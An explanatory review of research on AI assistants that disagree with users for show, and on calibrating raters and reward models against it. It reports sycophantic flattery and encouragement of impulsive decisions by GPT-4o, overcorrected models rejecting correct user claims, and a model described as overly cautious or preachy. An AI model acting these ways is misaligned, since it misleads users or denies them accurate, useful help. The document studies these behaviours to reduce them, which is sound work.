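Gilat Levy's 2004 model predicts contradiction for another reason. In the model, decision makers who want to look able go against public information too often, including other people's recommendations. As a simplified example, suppose an adviser is judging a business plan, and everybody knows that 70% of such plans are good. Experts can always tell whether a plan is good, but a novice's impression is right only 60% of the time. A novice who gets a bad impression should still recommend the plan, because it has a 61% chance of being good. If everyone gave their best advice, only experts would object, so an objection would prove that the adviser was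 an expert. A novice who wants to look like an expert therefore has a reason to object, at least if nobody will find out how the plan turned out.

| Model | What helps the adviser's reputation | Likely advice on a sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Prendergast (1993)** | Matching the listener's opinion | Approval, if the listener likes the plan |
| **Morris (2001)** | Not sounding like a biased adviser | Criticism, if listeners expect flattery |
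| **Levy (2004)** | Looking able | Criticism, if most people would approve |

These models can apply even to an assistant that doesn't care about its reputation. If raters reward answers that seem unbiased or clever, training makes such answers more common, whatever originally produced them.

The three models probably describe different raters. Prendergast's model fits users who like their own plans, and most chatbot experiments support it, since people gave better ratings to chatbots that took their side. Shapira and colleagues also expect training to produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts judge the answers, although they haven't tested this. Morris's model fits onlookers who are alert to flattery. Levy's fits raters who can't check the criticism and are impressed by it, like the students who thought negative book reviewers were more intelligent. Performative disagreement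 should therefore get higher ratings from contractors who judge other people's conversations than from users who judge their own.

### Disagreement as flattery

Some users may enjoy certain kinds of objections to their ideas. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that intelligent people often find open praise distasteful, so the best way to flatter them is to disagree without making them feel stupid. The ideal objection sounds reasonable but is easy to answer, perhaps by clarifying the original idea. Users can then feel that they welcome rigorous criticism and can stand up to it. They would enjoy a devastating criticism much less, and might dismiss the critic as rude and stupid.

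Goedecke writes that when he asked a model for comments on drafts of his blog posts, it sometimes suggested reordering an argument from A, B, C to B, A, C. When he made that change and showed the new version to the same model in a fresh conversation, it sometimes praised the draft but suggested A, B, C. He concludes that the model was offering superficial pushback that he could either accept happily or dismiss smugly.

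The loop suggests that the model had no real preference between the two orders, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to flatter Goedecke. An assistant asked for comments may simply pick something to suggest when it has nothing important to say. Goedecke reports his own experience, not an experiment, and he doesn't trace the habit to raters' votes.

But Goedecke's argument identifies a gap in the evidence from preference datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only strong challenges as inappropriate pushback, so the low win rates for such pushback don't measure how well his milder objections would do. If he is right, these could be the few needless objections that earn very high rewards, while most lose votes.

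### How to recognise performative disagreement

Performative disagreement could take several forms. The table gives a test for each form and example replies to the sound version of the soup plan, in which each order brings in $15.

| Form | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Objecting to everything** | "This doesn't work." | Submit the $9 and $15 plans. The assistant should object to the numbers only in the $9 plan. |
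| **Trivial objections** | "I'd describe the delivery area before the menu." | Make the change and ask again in a new conversation. The assistant shouldn't recommend changing it back. |
| **Objections the user has already answered** | "You may have forgotten to pay the courier." | Compare versions of the plan with and without the courier's fee. The objection should disappear when the plan includes it. |
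| **Objections soon withdrawn** | "I'm not convinced people will pay $15," then "Good point, they will." | Answer the objection with evidence in one conversation and with "I disagree" in another. Only the evidence should change the assistant's answer. |
| **Phrases that announce candour** | "I'll be brutally honest: this is a strong plan." | Compare answers with and without the phrase. It should go with better or franker advice, and not just higher ratings. |

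The first test is the most important, because performative disagreement doesn't depend on whether the claim deserves it. Suppose half of all plans are bad, and two assistants each object to 80% of the bad ones. One also objects to 10% of sound plans, and the other to 70%. They would look equally good if tested only on bad plans. But an objection from the first assistant raises the chance that a plan is bad from 50% to 89%, while an objection from the second raises it only to 53%.

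An assistant could also fail this test because it is bad at judging plans. To separate poor judgement from showing off, a researcher could first ask the assistant whether the plan is sound, in a setting where nobody seems to want criticism. If it usually says yes but objects when the user asks for "honest feedback", poor judgement can't be the whole explanation.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used another comparison that a researcher could adapt. They told four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models that their score depended on whether the answer was correct, and that either the user would see the answer and might respond, or only an independent grader would see it. A user's false belief swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that this kind of sycophancy isn't mainly an attempt to please whoever will see the answer.

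A researcher could run the same comparison with users who are right. If the assistant objected mostly when the user was watching, its objections would look performative. Objecting equally in both settings wouldn't rule out performance, because training may have made the objections a habit that no longer depends on who is watching.

### What user feedback did to GPT-4o

In the best-known case of user approval changing a commercial assistant, the assistant became more agreeable rather than less. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

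According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

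Before OpenAI released the update, a few of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's pre-release tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

User feedback seems to have made ChatGPT more flattering. If users generally rewarded bluntness as honesty, their feedback should have made it blunter, so this result counts against the idea that preference training leads to disagreement for show. The evidence is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once. Also, people who press the thumbs-up button are judging replies to themselves, so they are the raters we would least expect to reward an objection.

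### Overcorrection

After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training methods and instructions to explicitly steer models away from sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison published the instructions OpenAI used as a temporary fix, which told ChatGPT to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Training an assistant to be less sycophantic can make it disagree too much, even if no rater ever mistook disagreement for sincerity. This is called overcorrection, and it leads the model to reject users' correct claims as well. The cause is the developer's training target, because an assistant trained only to resist users can succeed by ignoring what they say.

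The way developers define sycophancy therefore matters. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic report on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. Measuring behaviour this way is harmless, but if a developer used a similar score as a reward, an assistant could earn some of it by pushing back and refusing to change its position, whether or not the user was right. The praise requirement would be harder to satisfy that way, because it depends on what the idea deserves.

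The measure used as a training target can also encourage a harsh tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes keeping one's own judgement from engaging constructively with the user's view, and warns that measures of "social sycophancy" may give a worse score to a model that disagrees considerately. The warm criticism of the $9 soup plan begins by acknowledging the user's work. A measure that counts this as sycophancy would favour the curt criticism, although both mention the same loss. Training an assistant to score well on such a measure could make it disagreeable even if no rater wanted it to be.

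Beigi and colleagues measured overcorrection by taking 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and adding a message in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted the correction in only 27.4% to 46.7% of cases, depending on the model.

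The researchers didn't report how often the models accepted corrections before this fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the stubbornness it caused. The table helps by comparing this fine-tuning with other methods on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The first column gives the model's accuracy when users suggested a wrong answer, and the second shows how often it accepted a right one.

| Method | Accuracy when the user is wrong | Accepts the correction when the user is right |
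|---|---|---|
| **Asking the model to think step by step** | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| **Fine-tuning against sycophancy** | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| **Reinforcement learning for correct answers** | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| **Beigi and colleagues' own method** | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The model that only reasoned step by step accepted most good corrections but also most bad suggestions. Fine-tuning made the model better at resisting bad suggestions but apparently worse at accepting good corrections. The researchers' own method, which rewards each step of reasoning that brings the model closer to the correct answer, did better in both cases. So a developer can reduce sycophancy without making the model more stubborn, at least on questions with known answers.

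The trade-off does appear in much newer models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models changed their answer when either the user or an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, suggested a different one. The suggested answer was right in half the cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

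Other models showed the same pattern. Instructions and other simple methods for reducing sycophancy made models follow users less often, but also made them follow reliable sources less often. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 among the four commercial models and 0.90 among two open ones. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and accepting corrections therefore seem to depend partly on the same mechanisms for using new information.

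An assistant that ignores a textbook may just be giving too much weight to its first answer, rather than disagreeing for show. Users may not be able to tell the difference, and a rater who admires an assistant for standing firm could be rewarding either.

### When a model leans against the user

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, developed a measure that can detect contrariness as well as sycophancy. They asked models debatable yes-or-no questions and added a hint that the user favoured one answer or the other. If p₁ is how often the model says "yes" when the user leans towards yes, and p₂ is how often it says "yes" when the user leans towards no, then the score is roughly:

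S = log₁₀(p₁ / p₂)

A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference. A positive score means the model leans towards the user, and a negative score means it leans away.

Most of the scores were positive. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged −0.06 on the debate questions and −0.35 when the user sounded certain. At −0.35, the model said "yes" less than half as often when the user confidently leaned towards yes as when the user confidently leaned towards no. The same model did lean towards the user on questions about personal conflicts.

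This resembles performative disagreement in that the user's opinion moved the answer in the opposite direction, even though it contained no new reason. But the models had to answer in a single word, which left no room for a show of candour. We also don't know what in Haiku's training produced the pattern.

The researchers tried two ways of reducing sycophancy. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models a little but made others more sycophantic. A longer prompt, which asked models to consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite, brought most scores close to zero. But it pushed Haiku, which already leaned against the user, further in that direction overall, with scores between −0.08 and −0.37 depending on how certain the user sounded.

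### Does a colder tone change the content?

So far we have treated tone and content as things training can reward separately, but in practice changing one may change the other. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote AI models' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies and tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

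Warmth training raised the models' error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also larger than average when users said they were sad. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the extra errors weren't simply due to a general loss of ability.

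To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers note that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Still, the same conversations and training method produced much worse results with warm replies than with cold ones.

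Rewarding curtness might also have a benefit. If raters preferred a cooler tone, even for bad reasons, training on their votes might reduce the agreement with false beliefs that seems to come with warmth. The assistant would then disagree more often when it should.

But the cold style was neutral, not irritable or rude, so the experiment doesn't show that making a model ruder would make it more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested users who stated false beliefs but not users who stated true ones, so a cold model that contradicted everybody could have done well on the questions about false beliefs.

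### Complaints that ChatGPT argues too much

In 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT disagreed with them for no reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, a user describes writing carefully qualified statements, such as that something is true of "some people". The model replied that this doesn't apply to everyone, as if the user had said it did. The user says the tone was friendly and the problem was the model's tendency to make unnecessary corrections.

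This is a clear example of objecting to something the user has already dealt with, and it shows that needless disagreement doesn't have to be disagreeable. The cause is less clear. The user thinks the model misunderstood them. In *How To Solve ChatGPT Opposition Bias?* (July 2026), a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, another user says that ChatGPT turned ordinary tasks into debates in ten different chats. A detailed reply lists possible causes, including conflicting instructions and losing track of a long conversation. It also mentions a similar complaint that blames training against sycophancy, but notes that this is only the complainant's hypothesis.

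OpenAI has acknowledged some related faults. Its March 2026 announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, says users had found the previous model overly cautious or preachy at times. The new model was supposed to add fewer unnecessary caveats, but it's the one the forum user complained about. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* reports that, in a later update to GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI wanted the model to adapt when users push back instead of repeating itself. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 change to the company's written rules that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

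Adding a caveat isn't quite the same as objecting, though, and OpenAI doesn't say in these announcements that its models were rejecting correct claims. We also can't tell from the complaints how common the problem is. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so even a very rare fault would annoy many people, and users who enjoyed being contradicted had little reason to post about it.

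### Raters, developers or other models?

If an assistant objects too often, the habit could have come from at least three places. Raters may have rewarded it, perhaps because it seemed sincere. Developers may have overcorrected for sycophancy. Or the assistant may have learned it from another model's answers, which its developers used for training.

The last possibility is easy to overlook because the training data can look harmless. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

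In many of those pairs, no human had chosen between the answers. The developers had used a large model to write every preferred answer and a small model to write every rejected one, expecting the assistant to learn from the difference in quality. The large model was also far more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a user who was wrong, yet the assistant learned to do it. When trained on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

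A habit of needless objection might spread in the same way if the preferred answers came from a contrary model, although the researchers didn't test this. The 0.6% doesn't show that the swapped version became contrary, because the test used only questions the model had answered correctly at first, where standing firm was always right.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If raters are responsible, a reward model trained only on their votes should score a needless objection to a sound plan above a reply that approves it. If raters reward the objection because it seems sincere, those who find it more sincere should be the ones who pick it. If the developer's target is responsible, the habit should appear when the developer adds that target, and the assistant should also become slower to accept good corrections. If the habit came from another model, it should weaken or reverse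 when the developer swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

Overcorrection is currently the best supported of the three explanations for an assistant that rejects correct claims. Researchers have found it in models trained to resist users, and simple attempts to reduce sycophancy in recent models have made them less responsive to good evidence. Nobody seems to have shown that raters' votes taught a reward model to favour needless objections, let alone that this happened because the raters thought the objections were sincere. The formula shows that such a habit could grow quickly if raters gave it even a small advantage, but it doesn't show that raters give it one.

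Testing the model after each stage of training, as Blank and colleagues did with OLMo 3, would show when a habit appeared and narrow down its cause. OpenAI doesn't publish the intermediate versions of ChatGPT's models or the votes it trains them on, so outsiders can't run this test on the assistant people are complaining about.

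## How could raters and reward models be calibrated against it?

A developer can check its own raters for this bias without knowing why other companies' assistants argue too much. It can show them replies that differ only in tone, or only in whether they disagree, and see which they pick. It can then test the reward model on the same replies. The developer can reduce any bias in either in several ways, but some would also discourage criticism that users need to hear.

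### A test with twelve cells

The test needs replies in three tones that agree or disagree with a user who is right or wrong, which makes 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2). For the soup plan, six replies cover all 12.

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Thanks for sharing your plan! Each order makes money, so it works." | "Thanks for sharing your plan! Each order loses money, so it fails." |
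| **Neutral** | "I have read your plan. Each order makes money, so it works." | "I have read your plan. Each order loses money, so it fails." |
| **Curt** | "Let's not waste time here. Each order makes money, so it works." | "Let's not waste time here. Each order loses money, so it fails." |

Raters judge these replies once for the $15 plan, where agreement is right, and once for the $9 plan, where disagreement is right. Every reply has twelve words, so a preference for long replies can't affect the result. The six replies make 15 pairs for each plan, of which six differ only in tone, three only in verdict, and six in both. A real test would need dozens of plans and other claims, and replies whose explanations vary in quality.

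A regression can then separate what raters reward:

logit P(A preferred) = b1 × quality difference + b2 × tone difference + b3 × disagreement difference + b4 × (disagreement difference × user wrong)

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), so this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward split into four parts. Each difference is reply A's score minus reply B's.

| Coefficient | What it multiplies | Value for a calibrated rater |
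|---|---|---|
| **b1** | Quality of explanation, as scored by experts | Positive |
| **b2** | Tone: 0 for warm, 1 for neutral, 2 for curt | About zero, or slightly negative if the developer wants to reward courtesy |
| **b3** | Disagreement: 1 if the reply disagrees, 0 if it agrees | Negative |
| **b4** | Disagreement again, but only when the user is wrong | Positive, and about twice the size of b3 |

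b3 is the reward for contradicting a user who is right, and b3 + b4 is the reward for contradicting one who is wrong. The experts' quality score has to leave out whether the verdict is correct. Otherwise a correct objection to the $9 plan would count both as better quality and as warranted disagreement, and the regression couldn't show which one raters were rewarding.

Suppose the test gives the invented values b1 = 0.8, b2 = 0.2, b3 = 0.1 and b4 = 0.9. Reply A is a curt objection, and reply B is a neutral agreement that is equally well explained. For the $15 plan, the logit is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so raters pick the objection 57% of the time. For the $9 plan, it is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so they pick it 77% of the time.

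These raters would score very well on a test that used only bad plans. But they slightly prefer an objection even when the plan is sound, and two-thirds of that preference comes from the objection's curt tone. Calibrated raters with b2 = 0, b3 = −1 and b4 = 2 would pick the objection 27% of the time when the plan is sound and 73% of the time when it is bad.

As we saw, a 54% majority can be enough to make a habit common, but detecting a bias that small takes many votes. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 54% from an even split, a researcher would need about 1,225 independent votes (7.84 × 0.25/0.04²) on pairs that differ only in tone.

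The regression also assumes that curtness has the same effect on votes whether a reply praises or criticizes. If raters think curtness makes criticism sound more honest but not praise, the researcher will need a fifth term for replies that are both curt and critical. Asking raters after they vote which reply seemed more sincere would help show why they voted as they did.

The researcher can run the same test on a reward model by comparing its scores directly, without any voting. If b2 is about zero for the raters but positive for the reward model, the problem lies in how the model learned from its data, and retraining the raters won't fix it.

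### Training raters

Warning raters about the bias may not make their ratings more accurate. Employers tried something similar with rater error training, which taught people who appraise staff about common mistakes such as the halo effect and undue leniency. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that many studies found this training reduced both. But only three studies published before 1981 also checked accuracy, and they found that the training didn't improve it and sometimes made it worse.

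In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley suggested that raters warned about rating errors were simply learning a new habit. People warned about leniency give lower marks, and people warned about the halo effect give each person more varied marks, whether or not those marks are deserved. A rater warned about sycophancy could mark down all agreement, including agreement with the $15 plan. A rater warned not to be impressed by rudeness could mark down the curt criticism of the $9 plan, even though it is correct.

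Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead, which teaches raters what good and bad performance look like. Trainers define each quality, show examples at several levels, let raters practise scoring, and then explain the correct score for each example. Raters could practise on the soup replies, learning to give the warm and curt objections to the $9 plan the same score for accuracy, and to give both a low score when the soup sells for $15.

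There is good evidence that frame-of-reference training works in staff appraisal. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, covered it along with three other kinds of rater training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest improvements was in how closely raters' scores on each quality correlated with experts' scores. This is encouraging because preference training depends on ranking replies correctly rather than on how generous the scores are.

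Stamoulis also found that the training improved accuracy. He expected raters with unusual standards to benefit most, but his accuracy results didn't show this, so a developer probably can't save money by training only those raters.

The method doesn't always work, though. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, although a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit.

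Nobody seems to have tested frame-of-reference training on people who rate AI answers. In the studies of staff appraisal, "accuracy" means agreement with experts, so if the experts who prepare the practice examples think blunt critics are more honest, the training will teach raters the same bias.

Another method is to train raters to observe carefully before they judge. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports that, in Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis, this training improved the accuracy of appraisals by 0.77 standard deviations and of observations by 0.49. But few researchers have studied the method, and one study was inconclusive. *Teaching raters to see*, an article about education in the health professions, describes exercises in which raters learn to separate what they observed from what they inferred.

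A rater of AI answers could do the same by writing down "says each order loses $2" before considering whether the reply seems honest. This wouldn't penalise the curt criticism, since it makes the same point as the warm one. It might also expose a polite but empty objection, because the rater would have nothing to write down.

### Changing the task

Changing what raters do may be easier than changing how they think. A developer could ask them for separate scores for accuracy, usefulness and tone instead of one overall choice, then decide how much each score should count. A curt but correct criticism would then lose marks only for tone. The halo effect could still make a blunt reply seem more accurate, so it would be safer to have different people give each score, or to show accuracy raters a version rewritten in a neutral tone.

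Raters also need to check facts before they vote. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving AI judges a reference answer, so that they check replies against the facts instead of going by what sounds plausible. Human raters could be given a reference too, such as a note that each order costs $11 to make and deliver. The paper also suggests running every comparison twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and calling it a tie or asking a person if the judge changes its choice.

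To stop judges from favouring long replies, they suggest cutting the longer reply to the length of the shorter one plus 20%, but that could backfire here. The original curt criticism of the soup plan has 13 words, so the warm one would end after 15, just before it mentions the loss. Writing replies of equal length avoids this problem.

Developers can also monitor raters by including items with known answers. Half of these should involve sound claims, to catch raters who always pick the objection. Twenty items give little information about one rater, since someone guessing would get between 6 and 14 right about 96% of the time. A few thousand answers from the whole workforce would show whether raters share a bias.

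Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a more representative group of annotators may better reflect people's objections to undeserved agreement. A developer could also mix people who judge replies to their own claims, who probably undervalue criticism, with onlookers, who may overvalue it. But these biases would cancel only if they were equally strong, so it would be better to record which kind of rater cast each vote and calculate b3 separately for each group.

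### Rules for people and rubrics for AI judges

Developers also write down how they want an assistant to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI constitutions tend to put safety first and haven't been enough to prevent social sycophancy, in which an assistant approves of users or their actions when it shouldn't.

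A useful standard has to distinguish courtesy from sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that annotators call a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed or implied a view, the reply moves towards that view, and the move damages the reply's "epistemic integrity", for instance by making it less accurate or leaving out a necessary correction. Warmth alone never counts, so the warm criticism of the $9 plan would not be called sycophantic. The researchers have piloted the rule on 48 examples and say it needs much broader testing.

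The rule doesn't cover needless objections, but a developer could easily reverse it. Raters would mark a reply down if it moved away from a view the user had expressed and became less accurate or less useful as a result. This would penalize a polite objection to the $15 plan but not the curt criticism of the $9 plan. It would also penalize honest mistakes, but raters should mark those down too.

Vaguer standards can have unintended effects when an AI judge applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritized its opposite. An AI judge then used each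 rubric to train a copy of the small model Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps.

The training method, called GRPO, shows how a judge's slight preference can matter. The model writes several replies to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes replies with a high "advantage" more likely:

advantage = (score − group average)/(group standard deviation)

Four replies with scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.1 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 2, 2, 9 and 9. If the replies are otherwise equally good, a judge that scores one tone slightly higher can therefore affect training as much as one that scores it much higher.

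Models trained on the rubrics that stressed the chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points before rounding. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from stressing the values and the rest from stressing their opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The gap grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500.

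The researchers had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. So the experiment shows that kindly worded rubrics can encourage undeserved agreement, but not that they usually do. The test also contained no claims labelled as valid, so we can't tell whether the opposite rubrics made models criticise users who were right. A rubric that stressed candour or independence might do that, and a developer could check by training a model on one and testing it on sound claims.

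Hints about which reply should win can sway AI judges too. Bhalla and Gligorić asked six models which of two answers was better and added a comment favouring one of them. Going by its average score, even the least affected model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the first answer about 1.8 times as often when the comment favoured it as when the comment didn't. An AI judge scoring replies to the soup plan will usually see that the user likes the plan, which is a similar hint.

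Checking that an AI judge agrees with people isn't enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a judge may match human votes because it shares their errors, and recommends testing whether its choices change with the wording of the question. If raters mistook curtness for honesty, a judge that made the same mistake would agree with them more often and so seem more accurate.

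### Correcting the votes

Chatbot Arena already corrects its leaderboard for some features of style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe adding a reply's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry formula:

logit P(A wins) = difference in model strength + γ × difference in style

The regression estimates γ, the weight of each style feature, together with each model's strength, so a model no longer gets credit just for writing long answers. The length feature is the difference in length between the two replies divided by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore give a value of 0.33 when the other reply has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when it has 500.

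After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect.

This correction doesn't include tone, but the method works with any feature a researcher can measure. A developer could include tone when fitting a reward model and then leave it out when scoring new replies. But tone may be related to something raters are right to reward. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and 80% of curt replies are accurate but only 60% of warm ones are. If raters choose at random when two replies are equally accurate, a curt reply will beat a warm one 60% of the time.

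If raters prefer blunt responses because they are more accurate, a correction that measures tone but not accuracy would wrongly treat that preference as bias and penalise the bluntness. It would also miss empty objections made in a pleasant tone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for hidden links like the one between tone and accuracy, and they hope to run randomised trials. Comparing pairs of responses matched for tone avoids the problem.

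Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data instead. A developer would sort conversations by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was to criticism and what the claim was about, then change how much each group counts. In the earlier example, objections won 65% of the time for the 600 bad plans and 40% for the 400 sound ones, or 55% overall.

An equal mix would still leave objections slightly ahead, at 52.5%. They would fall to 50% only if bad plans made up 40% of the data, since 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.50. The right balance therefore depends on both how people voted and how many claims were valid.

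Balancing ignores tone, so it doesn't penalise bluntness. It would remove the training signal that leads the reward model to favour objections in general, but it wouldn't train the model to recognise a good one, so a polite and empty objection could still score as well as a useful one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed votes without training models on them, so they haven't tested whether balancing would work.

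### Counterfactual pairs

A developer can also write new training pairs that contradict a bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). To measure each bias, they had a model rewrite a reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because any rewriting can change a reply in unintended ways. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

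The sycophantic versions mostly added flattery. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a reply that began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer that replaced its raters with AI judges could therefore introduce a bias that the raters didn't have.

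The reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of these pairs. Two judges can each pick flattery half the time but in different conversations, so matching averages don't show that they agree.

The researchers then took pairs in which neither reply had a particular fault, added that fault to the losing reply, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the winner. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, which is promising because polite but empty objections are often vague. The models did about as well as before on a general test of quality.

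For sycophancy, however, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The flattering reply was the rejected one in every new sycophancy pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already favored flattering replies less than people did.

If a developer wrote pairs in which the curt reply always lost, the reward model would learn to penalise bluntness even when it is warranted. To avoid this, the pairs should vary tone and content independently.

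| Plan | Reply that should win | Reply that should lose |
|---|---|---|
| **$9** | Curt criticism | Warm agreement |
| **$9** | Warm criticism | Curt agreement |
| **$15** | Curt agreement | Warm objection |
| **$15** | Warm agreement | Curt objection |

Curt replies and objections each win twice and lose twice. The reward model can't do better than chance by favouring either, so its scores have to depend on whether the plan works. The third row directly penalises an unfounded polite objection. If a small reward model can't do the arithmetic, these pairs should at least leave it with no general preference for objections.

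### Including other people's interests

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed pluralistic preference optimisation, a training method for questions about personal conflicts. A model identifies people the user's actions could affect, writes a range of replies, and predicts whether the user and each of those people would accept or veto each reply. Training then favours replies that everybody accepts over replies that somebody vetoes. For instance, if a user asks whether to let AI write their reviews of conference papers, the people who wrote the papers might veto a reply that approves.

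The method greatly reduced undeserved approval. The model sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in 34.1% of cases, down from 75.0%. When it was given each side's account of the same conflict in separate conversations, it told both people they were in the right 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%.

A model that condemned everybody would get perfect scores on both measures, so the researchers also measure how often a model condemns people Reddit users cleared and how often it condemns both sides of a conflict. A developer that uses the method should give these figures equal weight.

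The simulated people consider only whether a reply endorses the user or pushes back, so the method doesn't penalise warranted bluntness, but it also counts an empty objection as pushback. For the soup plan, a simulated lender might veto the reply "Launch it", but only if the model has detected the $2 loss.

As a side effect, the training also led some models to answer as if they were one of the people involved and to describe how hurt they felt. An extra round of training removed this habit. A method meant to make models more critical can therefore also teach them to display feelings they have no reason to have.

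### After training

Calibration may not last once an assistant knows something about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer whose assistant remembers its users should therefore repeat the twelve-cell test with profiles, perhaps starting with that of a user who admires blunt people.

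Warning users seems to do less than changing the model. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their interest in using it again by 0.11 to 0.15. A label that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

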